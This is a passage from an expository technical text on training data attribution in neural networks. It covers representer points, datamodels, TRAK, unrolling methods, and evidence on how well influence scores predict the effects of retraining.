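In *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018) split the model's output, before it is converted into probabilities, into one share for each training example. The shares add up exactly to the output if the last layer minimises a loss with a penalty on large weights.

Let $f_i$ be the list of features that the rest of the network passes to the last layer for training example $i$, and let $W$ be the last layer's weights, so that the output is $o_i = W f_i$. Training minimises

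$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i;\,W) + \lambda\,\lVert W\rVert^2$$

At the minimum the gradient with respect to $W$ is zero:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial o_i}\, f_i^\top + 2\lambda W = 0$$

Solving for $W$ expresses the weights as a sum over the training examples, and multiplying by the query's features $f_q$ gives the decomposition:

$$W f_q = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\,(f_i^\top f_q), \qquad \alpha_i = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\,\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial o_i}$$

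An example therefore gets a large share if its features resemble the query's and the model fits its label badly. In a classifier, each example has one share per class. Yeh and colleagues call examples with positive shares excitatory and those with negative shares inhibitory.

In the three-point model the feature is $x$ itself. Adding a penalty of $0.1\theta^2$ to the average loss lowers the best slope from 0.667 to 0.606. The prediction for the query is also 0.606, which is the sum of the shares from A (0.657), B (2.626) and C (−2.677).

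Two of these shares are more than four times the size of the prediction and almost cancel out. Their size depends heavily on the penalty. With a penalty of $0.01\theta^2$, the prediction is 0.660 and the shares are 5.67, 22.66 and −27.67. The shares also don't predict the effect of removing an example. C's share is −2.677, but refitting without C under the same penalty raises the prediction by only 0.32. The shares describe how the fitted weights are made up, and removing an example changes the other examples' shares too.

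To look for wrong labels, Yeh and colleagues rank examples by the size of $\alpha_i$ for the recorded class, a score that does not depend on any query. In the three-point model this puts C first. For a classifier with the usual loss, $\alpha_i$ for the recorded class is proportional to one minus the probability that the model gives that class, so sorting the training examples by their loss is simpler and gives the same ranking.

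The last layer of most networks does not meet the condition, so Yeh and colleagues refit it, with the penalty, to imitate the original model's outputs. On CIFAR-10, the refitted outputs correlated almost perfectly with the originals. Refitting took about 7 seconds. Scoring all training images for a query then took 0.1 seconds, compared with 267 seconds for influence functions. For more than 300 of 1,000 test images, influence functions gave every training image a score of exactly zero, because the loss is nearly flat where a model is confident. Representer points still gave usable values because they explain the output rather than the loss.

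Garima and colleagues object that the refitted model is a different model, so its shares may not be faithful to the original. Close agreement between the two models' outputs only partly answers this objection, since models can agree for different reasons. Because the refitted model is trained to imitate the original, $\alpha_i$ depends on the gap between the refitted and original outputs, and the recorded label affects it only through what the original model learned from that label.

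The method's larger limitation is that it treats the rest of the network as fixed. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) calls this its main disadvantage compared with influence functions, which can cover the whole model. Like influence functions restricted to the last layer, the method may give no credit to the images from which the network learned its features.

Representer points can suggest why a model makes a particular error. A model that Yeh and colleagues trained on animal photographs misclassified 15 of 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. All 12 had the same four training images among their top inhibitory examples. These four images showed antelopes alongside other animals, such as zebras or elephants, and carried the other animal's label. Such labels plausibly taught the model to suppress "antelope", but confirming this would require retraining without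 those images.

### Similarity, datamodels and TRAK

Embedding similarity compares the vectors a network computes for the query and for each training example, often those of its last hidden layer. It needs one pass through the network per example and no gradients. Some versions take the vectors from a separate model, and others, such as the search formula BM25, compare words instead. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, note that these methods are not based on what would happen if the example were absent, and do not identify harmful examples.

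Datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, rely on actual retraining. The researcher draws many random subsets of the training data, trains a model on each and records its output on the query. A linear regression then predicts the output from the list of examples that each subset contained:

$$\text{output}(S) \approx b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i$$

The weight $w_i$ is the example's score, its average effect when a random part of the other data is missing. This score handles duplicates better than the leave-one-out effect does. If each subset holds a random half of the data and the model needs only one of two identical photographs, each copy gets half of their joint effect instead of the zero it would get under leave-one-out. Estimating the weights requires a very large number of training runs.

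*TRAK* (2023) replaces most of that retraining with algebra. Close to its trained parameters $\theta^*$, a network's output is roughly linear in the parameters:

$$f(x;\,\theta) \approx f(x;\,\theta^*) + \nabla f(x;\,\theta^*)\cdot(\theta - \theta^*)$$

TRAK approximates the model's output $f$ as a linear function of the model's parameters. The gradient $\nabla f$ then serves as the input variables in a logistic regression, so the influence formula for logistic regression applies. Before applying the formula, TRAK shortens the gradients by random projection to keep the Hessian small. It also averages the results over several separately trained models. TRAK requires a differentiable model, and its scores are only as good as the linear approximation.

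### Differentiating through training

Unrolling methods treat the whole training run as one long calculation and compute how its result would respond to a change in an example's weight. Unlike TracIn, they follow what later steps do to an example's effect. When the parameters shift by a small amount before a step, the step also changes, and the shift afterwards is $(I - \eta H)$ times as large, where $H$ is the Hessian of the examples in that step. The final parameters therefore respond to the weight $w_z$ of example $z$ at the rate

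$$\frac{d\theta_T}{dw_z} = -\sum_{t:\,z_t = z} \eta_t\,(I - \eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I - \eta_{t+1}H_{t+1})\,\nabla L(z;\,\theta_t)$$

Suppose training starts from a slope of 0 with a step size of 0.1 and visits A, B and C once each, in that order. A's step raises the slope by 0.1. B's step multiplies that difference by 0.6 and C's step multiplies it by 0.9, leaving 0.054. The final slope is 0.314 with all three steps and 0.260 without A's, a difference of exactly 0.054.

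Unrolling, which differentiates through the steps of training, does not assume that training reached a minimum, and it can account for when the model saw an example. *GUILD* (2026), which uses these derivatives to choose demonstrations for training robots, explains that a naive implementation needs a lot of memory because it saves the model after every step and then works backwards through the saved copies. According to Bae and colleagues, the largest model used with exact unrolling by 2024 had about 300,000 parameters.

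Their own method, SOURCE, avoids this by dividing training into a few segments and treating the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. Over $K$ steps of size $\eta$, it multiplies a gradient in a direction of curvature $\sigma$ by

$$\frac{1 - e^{-\eta K \sigma}}{\sigma}$$

Where the curvature is high, this multiplier is close to $1/\sigma$, as in an influence function. Where the loss is nearly flat, it is close to $\eta K$, because the parameters can move only a limited distance in $K$ steps. With 100 steps of size 0.1 and a curvature of 0.001, the multiplier is about 10, where an undamped influence function would use 1,000. Damping of $1/(\eta K)$, here 0.1, has nearly the same effect. Bae and colleagues therefore give a reason for damping and a way to choose its strength from the length of training. With several segments, SOURCE can also score an example from an early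 stage of training, such as pre-training, separately from later stages. Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints, on models of up to 120 million parameters.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the derivative exactly by working backwards through the training run. It uses an algorithm called REPLAY, which keeps only a few saved states at a time and recomputes the others as needed. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) introduced REPLAY and applied it to models of up to 2 billion parameters.

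MAGIC requires the outcome of training to change smoothly when the data weights change slightly, which isn't true of many standard training procedures. Ilyas and Engstrom found that one remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the resulting model as the starting point. The scores then leave out whatever the model learned from the data in those first steps.

MAGIC also fixes the random starting parameters and the order of the data, so its scores apply to one particular model. SOURCE, datamodels and TRAK try to estimate the average effect of training examples over many possible training runs. Scores for a particular model are what someone needs to investigate why a deployed model made a certain error. The average may be more useful to someone who plans to clean the data and train again, because the next model will come from a new run.

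### What each method costs and needs

| Method | What the score estimates | What it needs saved | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Effect of removal on a model trained to its minimum | The final model | A curvature calculation, then a gradient per training example |
| TracIn | Fall in the query's loss when training used the example | Several checkpoints and their step sizes | A gradient per training example per checkpoint |
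| Representer points | Share in the last layer's output | The features of each training example | Refitting the last layer once |
| Embedding similarity | How alike the network's vectors are | One vector per training example | One pass per training example |
| Datamodels | Average effect over random subsets | Each subset's members and output | Very many training runs |
| TRAK | Effect in a linearised model, averaged over runs | Shortened gradients from several models | Several training runs, plus gradients |
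| SOURCE | Average effect on the final model of a run | About six checkpoints | About six times that of influence functions |
| MAGIC | Effect on one particular model | The starting state, data order and random choices | Three to five training runs per query |

Which method is fastest depends on the number of queries. For a single CIFAR-10 query, Ilyas and Engstrom found that TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long as MAGIC. But MAGIC's running time grows in proportion to the number of queries, while theirs stays roughly constant, so MAGIC soon becomes slower. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*. One backward pass can return the scores for any weighted mixture of queries, so they estimate the scores for all the individual queries from a few well-chosen mixtures.

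All of the gradient methods need the model's parameters, which companies that sell access to a model rarely release. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested substitute models trained on the same data. A substitute with the same general architecture gave similar scores even if its size differed, but one with a different architecture did not. Scores from untrained networks were also somewhat informative, which suggests that part of what these methods measure comes from the data and the architecture rather than from what a particular model learned.

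### How far the methods agree

For the three-point model, influence functions, TracIn and representer points all give each example the same sign, but the most important example differs. It is C under influence functions and, by a small margin, under representer points, but B under TracIn. Yeh and colleagues saw something similar on CIFAR-10. For one test image, influence functions and representer points both scored pictures of dogs as helpful and pictures of horses as harmful, yet some training images had a large representer value and no influence.

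The broadest comparison is Schoenegger and Roth's *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models*, from November 2026. They fine-tuned seven language models of up to 8 billion parameters on five datasets each, and scored 1,000 random documents per model and dataset with 12 methods from four families: gradients, the model's internal states, separate embedding models and word overlap. The gradient family included Grad-Dot and an influence function, but the study did not cover representer points, TRAK, SOURCE or MAGIC.

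Methods from different families ranked the documents very differently. The rank correlation between gradient methods and embedding models was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, a task where chance accuracy is 0.5. Accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only within a family. Word overlap and embedding models were the only cross-family pairing to exceed 0.65. The pattern was similar for all seven models.

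Even within the gradient family, plain gradient scores and influence function scores had a negligible rank correlation, although the pairwise predictions were fairly accurate. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that methods can agree on the relative importance of individual documents without agreeing on the full ranking. A less favourable explanation is that they fitted the predictor separately for each query, so it could learn that a high score from one method goes with a low score from the other. An accuracy of 0.75 corresponds to a Kendall rank correlation of about 0.5 or −0.5, and such values can average to almost zero only if the sign varies between queries. The documents at the top of the two lists would then often be quite different. The influence function in this study also used a rough approximation of the inverse Hessian, and a better one might bring its scores closer to those of the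 other methods.

The methods also disagree when the right answer is known. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a 4-billion-parameter language model invented facts, then measured what share of the documents stating a fact each method ranked at the top. With one document per fact, TRAK found about 90% and EK-FAC 70%, while TracIn, SOURCE and the other gradient methods stayed below 35%. With 50 documents per fact, TRAK fell below 10% and EK-FAC to 45%. Simple word matching did well throughout because each invented fact used distinctive words.

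Details of the calculation mattered as much as the choice of method. The usual loss gives almost no gradient to words the model already predicts confidently, even when those words state the fact. Yu and colleagues changed the loss used for the gradients to remove this effect, and scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens instead of averaging over all tokens. In one of their hardest settings, the share of correct documents that Grad-Dot found rose from 1% to 100%.

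## How well the scores match what happens on retraining

Koh and Liang compared their influence scores with the results of retraining on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For logistic regression, they took a misclassified digit and the 500 training images with the largest scores, and the predicted changes in the loss on that digit closely matched the actual changes. For a convolutional network, a common type of image network, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86, even though the loss was not convex and training had not converged.

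That was encouraging given that the formula's assumptions did not hold, but the test was easy. The network had only 2,616 parameters and was trained on a tenth of the images. After removing each image, Koh and Liang continued training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps instead of starting again. They also tested only the 100 training images with the largest scores, so the test could not reveal images with a large real effect but a small score.

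Estimated and actual changes can also be highly correlated when the estimates have large errors. In the three-point model from the earlier sections, the correlation is 0.85, although the formula underestimates the effect of removing B by a factor of six. Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the changes, is 1.

### Depth, width and the choice of query

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, repeated the comparison on larger and larger networks. They began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, because it can be modeled by a network small enough to compute the exact Hessian. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and the correlation was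 also much lower in networks eight layers deep than in shallow ones. Replacing the exact Hessian with the stochastic approximation made little difference, so the approximation did not cause most of the error on Iris.

For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used two test images per network as queries, the one with the highest loss and one with median loss. For each query, they removed the 40 most influential training images one at a time. The table gives the rank correlations for networks trained with weight decay, ordered from the smallest architecture to the deepest.

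| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Each figure comes from one query and 40 removals, so chance could move it by about 0.15. The small differences therefore mean little, but the drop from the top of the table to the bottom is too large to dismiss as chance. Weight decay had less consistent effects. On MNIST, the small network's correlation for the highest-loss query was only 0.35 without weight decay, but on CIFAR-10 three of the five networks had higher correlations without it, including ResNet-18 (0.69 without, 0.42 with).

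Even for the small network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image. The correlations also dropped sharply when Basu and colleagues used training images from the 30th percentile of the scores instead of the most influential ones. Scores that far down the ranking are close together, so small errors are enough to change their order.

Their last test used ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, and a ResNet-50 with 25.5 million parameters. For two random queries, they removed each of the top 50 training images, one at a time, and trained for two more passes through the data. The correlations between the influence scores and the measured changes in loss were below 0.15. When they ran the same two extra passes without removing anything, one query's loss fell by 0.679 and the other's rose by 0.066. Further training alone could therefore change the loss by more than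 removing one image plausibly would, so the low correlations are partly due to a flaw in the test.

### Objections to the test

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each setting and found no statistically significant effect of depth or width. They suggest that the earlier result came from too few repetitions. However, they calculated influence only for the last layer and retrained only that layer. With the other layers fixed, the problem is close to logistic regression at any depth, so it is less surprising that they found no significant effect of depth.

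With ten repetitions on MNIST and CIFAR-10, they found a significant correlation only for a small, fully connected network on MNIST, and the correlation fell sharply as the number of parameters grew. Their results on larger networks agree with those of Basu and colleagues, so the dispute is mainly about the cause.

Epifano and colleagues blame the test for two reasons. First, rank correlation ignores the size of the effects. They show one case on Iris where the estimates nearly match the real changes and one on MNIST where they differ greatly, yet both have a rank correlation of about 0.85. Second, the test starts retraining from the trained parameters. On Iris, the query's loss settled smoothly during retraining, but on MNIST it jumped sharply, as if the network had left the minimum for which the influence was calculated.

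Both objections are reasonable, and the ImageNet control supports the second. They make a low correlation hard to interpret, but they are not evidence that the scores are accurate. If anything, the first would make some of the high correlations less impressive.

### What the formula estimates in a deep network

Another reply is that the formula fairly accurately estimates something other than the effect of leave-one-out retraining. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) splits the difference between the computed score and the result of leave-one-out retraining into five parts.

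1. The warm-start gap arises because a network has many minima. Retraining from a new random start can end far from the original model, while the formula describes only what happens nearby.
2. The proximity gap comes from damping, which has the same effect as penalising movement away from the trained parameters.
3. The non-convergence gap arises when training stopped early. Retraining to the end then improves the fit to all the other examples as well, and this can outweigh the effect of the removal.
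4. The linearisation error comes from treating the response to a full removal as proportional to the response to a slight change in weight.
5. The solver error comes from computing the inverse Hessian only approximately.

In experiments on classification, regression, image reconstruction and language modelling, the first three parts accounted for most of the difference. For most networks, the last two were at least ten times smaller. Bae and colleagues therefore call the first three "gaps" and reserve "error" for the last two.

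They then define an objective for which the first three gaps disappear. Let $\theta^s$ be the parameters at which training stopped, and $f(x_i;\theta)$ the model's output for training example $i$. To remove $z$, one minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i\big(f(x_i;\theta),\, f(x_i;\theta^s)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2 - \frac{1}{n}\,L(z;\theta)$$

The solution is the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. The term $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the new output $u$ has moved from the old output $u'$:

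$$D_i(u,u') = L_i(u) - L_i(u') - \nabla L_i(u')\cdot(u-u')$$

For a loss that is convex in the outputs, such as squared error or the usual classification loss, this is never negative, and it is zero when the outputs are the same. The first two terms of the objective are therefore lowest at $\theta^s$, whether or not training had converged. Minimizing the third term raises the loss on $z$. The PBRF describes a model that fits $z$ less well while changing its other predictions and its parameters as little as possible.

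The curvature of the first two terms at $\theta^s$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix plus $\lambda I$, so deriving the influence function with this objective gives exactly the damped formula researchers use for neural networks.

The three-point model illustrates the non-convergence gap. Suppose training stops at a slope of 0.5 instead of continuing to 0.667. If we delete A and train to the end, the slope rises to 0.6, because the extra training raises it more than removing A lowers it. The query's loss falls from 0.125 to 0.08, so A appears harmful even though it is identical to the query. Minimising the PBRF objective, with $\lambda = 0$, lowers the slope to 0.4 and raises the query's loss to 0.18, so A correctly appears helpful. The influence formula predicts a rise of 0.042, compared with 0.055 for the PBRF.

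The PBRF has since become the usual justification for the formula. Anthropic adopted it for language models in 2023. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped formula as the exact influence for the PBRF's objective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents the PBRF as the response to the original formula's poor results in practice.

The argument is convincing for the non-convergence gap, because someone asking what one example did doesn't want to measure the effect of longer training. It is less convincing for the warm-start gap. Someone who plans to delete ten examples and train a new model from scratch needs to know what that model will do, and they can't learn this from close agreement with the PBRF. The PBRF is a more suitable target for someone who only wants to know which examples support the current model's prediction.

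### How long a prediction holds during further training

Even when training continues from the same parameters, the estimates soon stop matching the actual changes in loss. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, studied a BERT language model trained to classify the sentiment of sentences and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. For each of 32 training examples, they continued training from a saved checkpoint with that example's weight slightly reduced, and measured the change in loss on 16 test examples after each step.

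For BERT, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was high after a few steps, then fell quickly and fluctuated around zero. The ResNet's correlation was never as high and declined steadily. Random variation between runs cannot explain these declines, because Schioppa and colleagues used the same batches in the same order and fixed the other random choices.

Their explanation is that a small difference in parameters grows as training continues. If $\theta_{\varepsilon,T}$ are the parameters after $T$ steps with one example's weight changed by $\varepsilon$, and $\theta_{0,T}$ the parameters without the change, they prove that

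$$\lVert\theta_{\varepsilon,T}-\theta_{0,T}\rVert \le C\,\varepsilon\sum_{s<T}\eta_s\Big(1+\exp\big(2A\sum_{s<T}\eta_s\big)\Big)$$

Here $\eta_s$ is the size of step $s$, $C$ limits how much the change in weight can alter a gradient, and $A$ limits how quickly the loss and its gradient vary with the parameters. In the paper's experiments, the distance between the two models grew exponentially with the total step size, which an upper bound alone does not guarantee. Once the models are far apart, an estimate that assumes a small movement no longer applies.

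*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) also compared scores with the results of further training and found the same decline, especially for first-order methods, which use gradients without curvature.

Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence scores are suited to short periods of further training. To correct an error, they took the 50 most influential examples, relabeled those that supported the wrong answer, and trained on the set for at most 50 steps. For BERT, this worked much better than using random examples with the same label. On CIFAR-10, it raised the success rate by only 2% on average.

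### When training randomness exceeds the effect

A random seed sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. If changing the seed alters the query's loss more than removing one example does, comparing one run with the example and one without it cannot reveal a stable leave-one-out effect. An average effect over many seeds still exists, but measuring it can take many runs. If the standard deviation of the loss across seeds is ten times the example's effect, reducing the standard error to half the effect would take about 800 runs with the example and 800 without it. The effect is even harder to measure in larger datasets. Epifano and colleagues point out that one example has a weight of 1/150 in Iris but only about 1/60,000 in MNIST, so its effect shrinks towards zero.

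Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *F-INE*, showed that the scores can be sensitive to the order of the training data. They trained a small network on MNIST images twice, swapping only the first two images of one class. The first image scored high when the network saw it early and much lower when it came later. Influence functions, TracIn and TRAK all selected noticeably different sets of influential examples when the order changed.

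Some of this variation reflects real differences between the runs. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) tracked how the influence of examples changed during training. Examples from the earliest phase lost much of their influence but still ended with more than later ones. Examples from the next phase ended with the least, because subsequent training largely erased their effect. An example's score can therefore be correct for one run and still depend on when the example was used in that run.

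Panda and colleagues propose treating influence as a statistical test. An example is influential if someone who saw only the results of training could easily tell whether it had been in the data. Their algorithm, f-INE, approximates this test with a single training run. After each pass through the data, it measures how well the query's gradient matches the gradients of two random batches, one with the example and one without. The score is roughly the signed distance between the two resulting distributions, in standard deviations.

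This can distinguish examples with the same average effect. One example might change accuracy by 0.1% in every run, and another by 1% in one run out of ten. Someone who will retrain once should care more about the first, while someone who will train many models and keep the best might care more about the second.

On Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, f-INE's scores varied less between three seeds than those of LESS, a version of TracIn for language models. The standard deviation relative to the mean was 64% lower on average. But stable scores can still be inaccurate, since a method that gave every example a fixed arbitrary number would be perfectly stable. The experiments tested stability and the recovery of planted examples, not agreement with retraining. f-INE's measurements also come from successive stages of one run, which are only a substitute for independent runs.

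### Errors in the estimated change in loss

Most attempts to improve influence functions focus on the inverse Hessian, which is used to estimate how the parameters would change. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* that with noisy training data, the main problem is the next step, converting the parameter change into a change in loss. The usual formula assumes that the loss changes linearly with the parameters. If the loss curves sharply around the trained parameters, the result can be badly wrong even when the estimated parameter change is perfect.

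In the three-point model, this error halved the estimate for B. The missing half of the rise in loss is exactly the quadratic term, $\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top H_q\,\Delta\theta$, where $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the parameters and $H_q$ is the curvature of the query's loss.

Ye and colleagues tune the model on a clean validation set to find a flat minimum, where small parameter movements barely change the loss, and then score training examples with the quadratic term. They tested how well the scores separated wrong labels from right ones on CIFAR-10 images with human labeling errors, using the AUC, where 0.5 is chance. Changing only the loss estimate raised the AUC from 0.415 to 0.959, and also changing the estimated movement raised it to 0.965.

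This comparison exaggerates how much the straight-line estimate matters for an ordinary model. Tuning on the validation set pushes the validation gradient towards zero, and the standard formula multiplies by that gradient, so it was bound to do badly there. Ordinary training gives better evidence for Ye and colleagues' diagnosis. Influence functions and TracIn both became worse at finding wrong labels as validation accuracy fell, although they estimate the movement differently. The new scores are always positive, so they do not distinguish helpful from harmful examples. Ye and colleagues also judged the scores by the errors these found rather than by retraining.

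### The linear datamodeling score

Because the effect of a single removal is so hard to measure, many researchers now remove much more data at once and compute the linear datamodeling score (LDS), introduced earlier for comparing Hessian approximations. Let $S_1,\dots,S_m$ be the random subsets, each containing, for example, half of the training data, and $f(S_j)$ the output for the query after training one or more models on $S_j$. The attribution scores $\tau_i$ predict that output by simple addition:

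$$g(S_j) = \sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i$$

The LDS then compares the order of the predicted and actual outputs:

$$\text{LDS} = \rho\big(\,[g(S_1),\dots,g(S_m)],\;[f(S_1),\dots,f(S_m)]\,\big)$$

A value of 1 means the scores put all the subsets in the right order, and 0 means no relationship. Researchers usually average this value over many queries.

Removing half the data usually changes the output far more than removing one example, and averaging several models per subset reduces the remaining noise. The LDS therefore avoids much of the problem that spoiled the ImageNet test, but it requires many training runs. It also measures something less specific, because the sum for each subset contains thousands of scores. A method can do well by getting many small effects roughly right while misordering the ten largest. The LDS also ignores scale. In the three-point model, with the three possible pairs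 of points as subsets and the negative loss as the output, influence functions achieve an LDS of 1 despite the sixfold error for B.

The random choices made in retraining also affect how well the scores match. MAGIC's scores apply to one run, so if the retrained models share that run's starting parameters and data order, the remaining error comes from using a derivative to estimate the effect of fully removing an example and from adding up the separate effects. That error should be small when researchers remove little data and grow as they remove more. SOURCE and TRAK estimate an average over runs, so a test with only one retrained model per subset counts random variation as error. LDS values for MAGIC and TRAK are comparable only if the retraining procedure suits both methods.

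### Deleting and reweighting examples in language models

For language models, a practical test is whether changing the high-influence examples changes the model's behaviour as predicted. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, using abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer, as the behaviour. Luo, Wang and colleagues used EK-FAC to score the examples for fine-tuning, the later stage of training that teaches a model how to respond. They selected the 2.5% of examples predicted to encourage abstention most and the 2.5% predicted to discourage it most, then deleted each group or doubled its weight and retrained. Every run used the same base model and data order.

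The effects were weak and inconsistent, and some were the opposite of those predicted. They also did not vary consistently with the strength of the reweighting. Luo and colleagues also cite studies by Li and colleagues (2025) and Lee and colleagues (July 2026), in which deleting or reweighting examples chosen by influence often worked little better than doing the same to random examples.

Rewriting the answers in the selected examples had a much larger effect. The models abstained more when the new answers were abstentions and less when the new answers were attempts at the question. Both changes were larger than those from rewriting randomly chosen examples.

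Results from a test on refusing harmful requests were similar but less clear. On one benchmark, the original model scored 0.792. Deleting the supposedly helpful examples and deleting the supposedly harmful ones both gave 0.784. Rewriting the helpful examples as refusals raised the score to 0.880, while rewriting random examples the same way gave 0.795. Rewriting the helpful examples to comply lowered the score to 0.334, but doing the same to random examples lowered it almost as much, to 0.346.

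The scores were useful for finding examples related to the behaviour, but they did not predict what would happen without those examples. Several of the errors already described could be responsible. The formula assumes tiny changes to the data, and removing 2.5% is a large one. Fine-tuning may also continue long after the estimates stop being accurate. In addition, the scores predicted the probability of a fixed set of answers, whereas the test counted how often the model abstained in its own words.

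### What the errors do to a top-ten list

A user normally sees only the examples with the highest scores, so an error matters if it moves an example across the cut-off. Underestimating every effect by the same factor leaves the list unchanged, but underestimating only the effects of high-leverage examples, as happened to B, can remove the most important example. A sign error puts an example on the wrong list, so a user looking for harmful data sees helpful data instead.

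Random errors make a short list of top-scoring examples less accurate than the correlations suggest. Suppose a training set has 50,000 examples and both the estimated and the real effects follow a normal distribution. If the correlation between them is 0.9, the estimated top ten would include only about four of the real top ten, and at 0.5 it would usually include none. In practice, scores often include a few extreme values, like those of the four children in the hospital data, and these examples are much more likely to stay in the top ten. When the tenth score is barely higher than the hundredth, the top-ten list is not very reliable.

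Because the scores depend on the seed, the list may not apply to the next version of the model. When retraining is practical, a user can compute the list for several seeds and give more weight to examples that appear repeatedly.

If the scores estimate the PBRF, the list may be right about the current model, but deleting all ten examples and retraining could still leave the prediction unchanged, because the new model can learn the same thing from the remaining data. The user might then wrongly conclude that the examples had never mattered.

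People who supply data can also distort the scores deliberately. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* that one participant in distributed training could inflate its measured contribution without reducing the model's accuracy.

The list of top-ranked training images may not show any of these errors. For a photograph of a kit fox, one of the two ImageNet queries, the 25 highest-ranked training images that Basu and colleagues display include a red wolf and a dingo, but also an iguana and an African elephant. The correlation between the scores and the effects of retraining was below 0.15, so there was little reason to trust any of the four. Yet a user would probably accept the wolf and the dingo as an explanation and dismiss the other two as noise.

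## Choosing which examples the user sees

An attribution method scores every training example for each query, so a set of 50,000 images produces 50,000 scores, but a user will look at only a handful of the images. The simplest display shows the most helpful examples, from the top of the ranking, and the most harmful, from the bottom. Koh and Liang showed the two most helpful images for each model they compared, and *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) showed the top five. With two classes, changing the query's label reverses the ranking, as *AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) proves for the usual loss. The examples that most support a wrong answer are therefore the most harmful to the right one.

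The display also needs to show both the recorded label and the network's prediction for each training example. Barshan and colleagues trained a network to guess the language of a surname and asked why it classified "Vasyukov" as Russian. The most influential training names included Tokovoi, Nasikan and Bakai, which were all labeled Russian but which the network misclassified as Japanese. Showing only the predictions might lead a user to think the training data were mislabeled, and showing only the recorded labels would hide the network's errors.

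Displaying the scores also lets the user see whether a few examples score far higher than the rest, as the four children did in the hospital data. Some displays also highlight the words or pixels that matter within each training example.

### Why the same examples keep appearing

An influence score combines the size of a training example's effect on the model with how well that effect matches the query. Let $u_z = H^{-1/2}\nabla L(z;\,\theta)$ be the example's gradient after half of the curvature correction, and define $u_q$ in the same way for the query. Apart from the factor $1/n$, the influence score is

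$$u_q^\top u_z = \lVert u_q\rVert\;\lVert u_z\rVert\;\cos(u_q, u_z)$$

The length of $u_q$ is the same for every training example, so it does not affect the ranking. The length of $u_z$ is the square root of the example's self-influence and does not depend on the query. Only the cosine measures how well the example matches the query. Because the ranking depends on the product of length and cosine, an example with a length of 50 and a cosine of 0.1 outranks one with a length of 4 and a cosine of 0.9. Outliers and mislabeled examples tend to have high losses and therefore large gradients, which puts them near the top for many unrelated queries.

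Barshan and colleagues counted how many different training images appeared in the top-five lists for 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Only 4,869 images filled the 50,000 places, and the network gave their recorded labels an average probability of just 0.51.

This is useful to someone auditing the data, who wants to see the examples the model fits badly, but much less useful to someone asking about one prediction, because they may get the same odd picture whether the prediction is about a dog or a truck.

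An example that keeps appearing can also be hard to interpret. *LoRIF* describes a fine-tuning example in which an assistant adds a disclaimer and then writes the hateful monologue a user asked for. It ranked first for many queries on other sensitive subjects, including a legal case about negligence. *LoRIF* suggests that the model had learned a general habit of disclaiming and then complying. That would be useful to know, but an example with an unusually large gradient could rank first for many queries without teaching such a habit. Rewriting the example and retraining would help to distinguish these explanations.

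### Dividing out the overall effect

RelatIF looks for the example that could change the query's loss the most while changing the model as a whole only slightly. If an example's weight changes by $\epsilon$, the parameters move a distance of about $\epsilon\,\lVert H^{-1}\nabla L(z;\,\theta)\rVert$. Limiting this distance to a fixed amount limits $\epsilon$, and the largest possible change in the query's loss is then proportional to the size of

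$$\text{RelatIF}(z,q) = \frac{\nabla L(q;\,\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z;\,\theta)}{\lVert H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z;\,\theta)\rVert}$$

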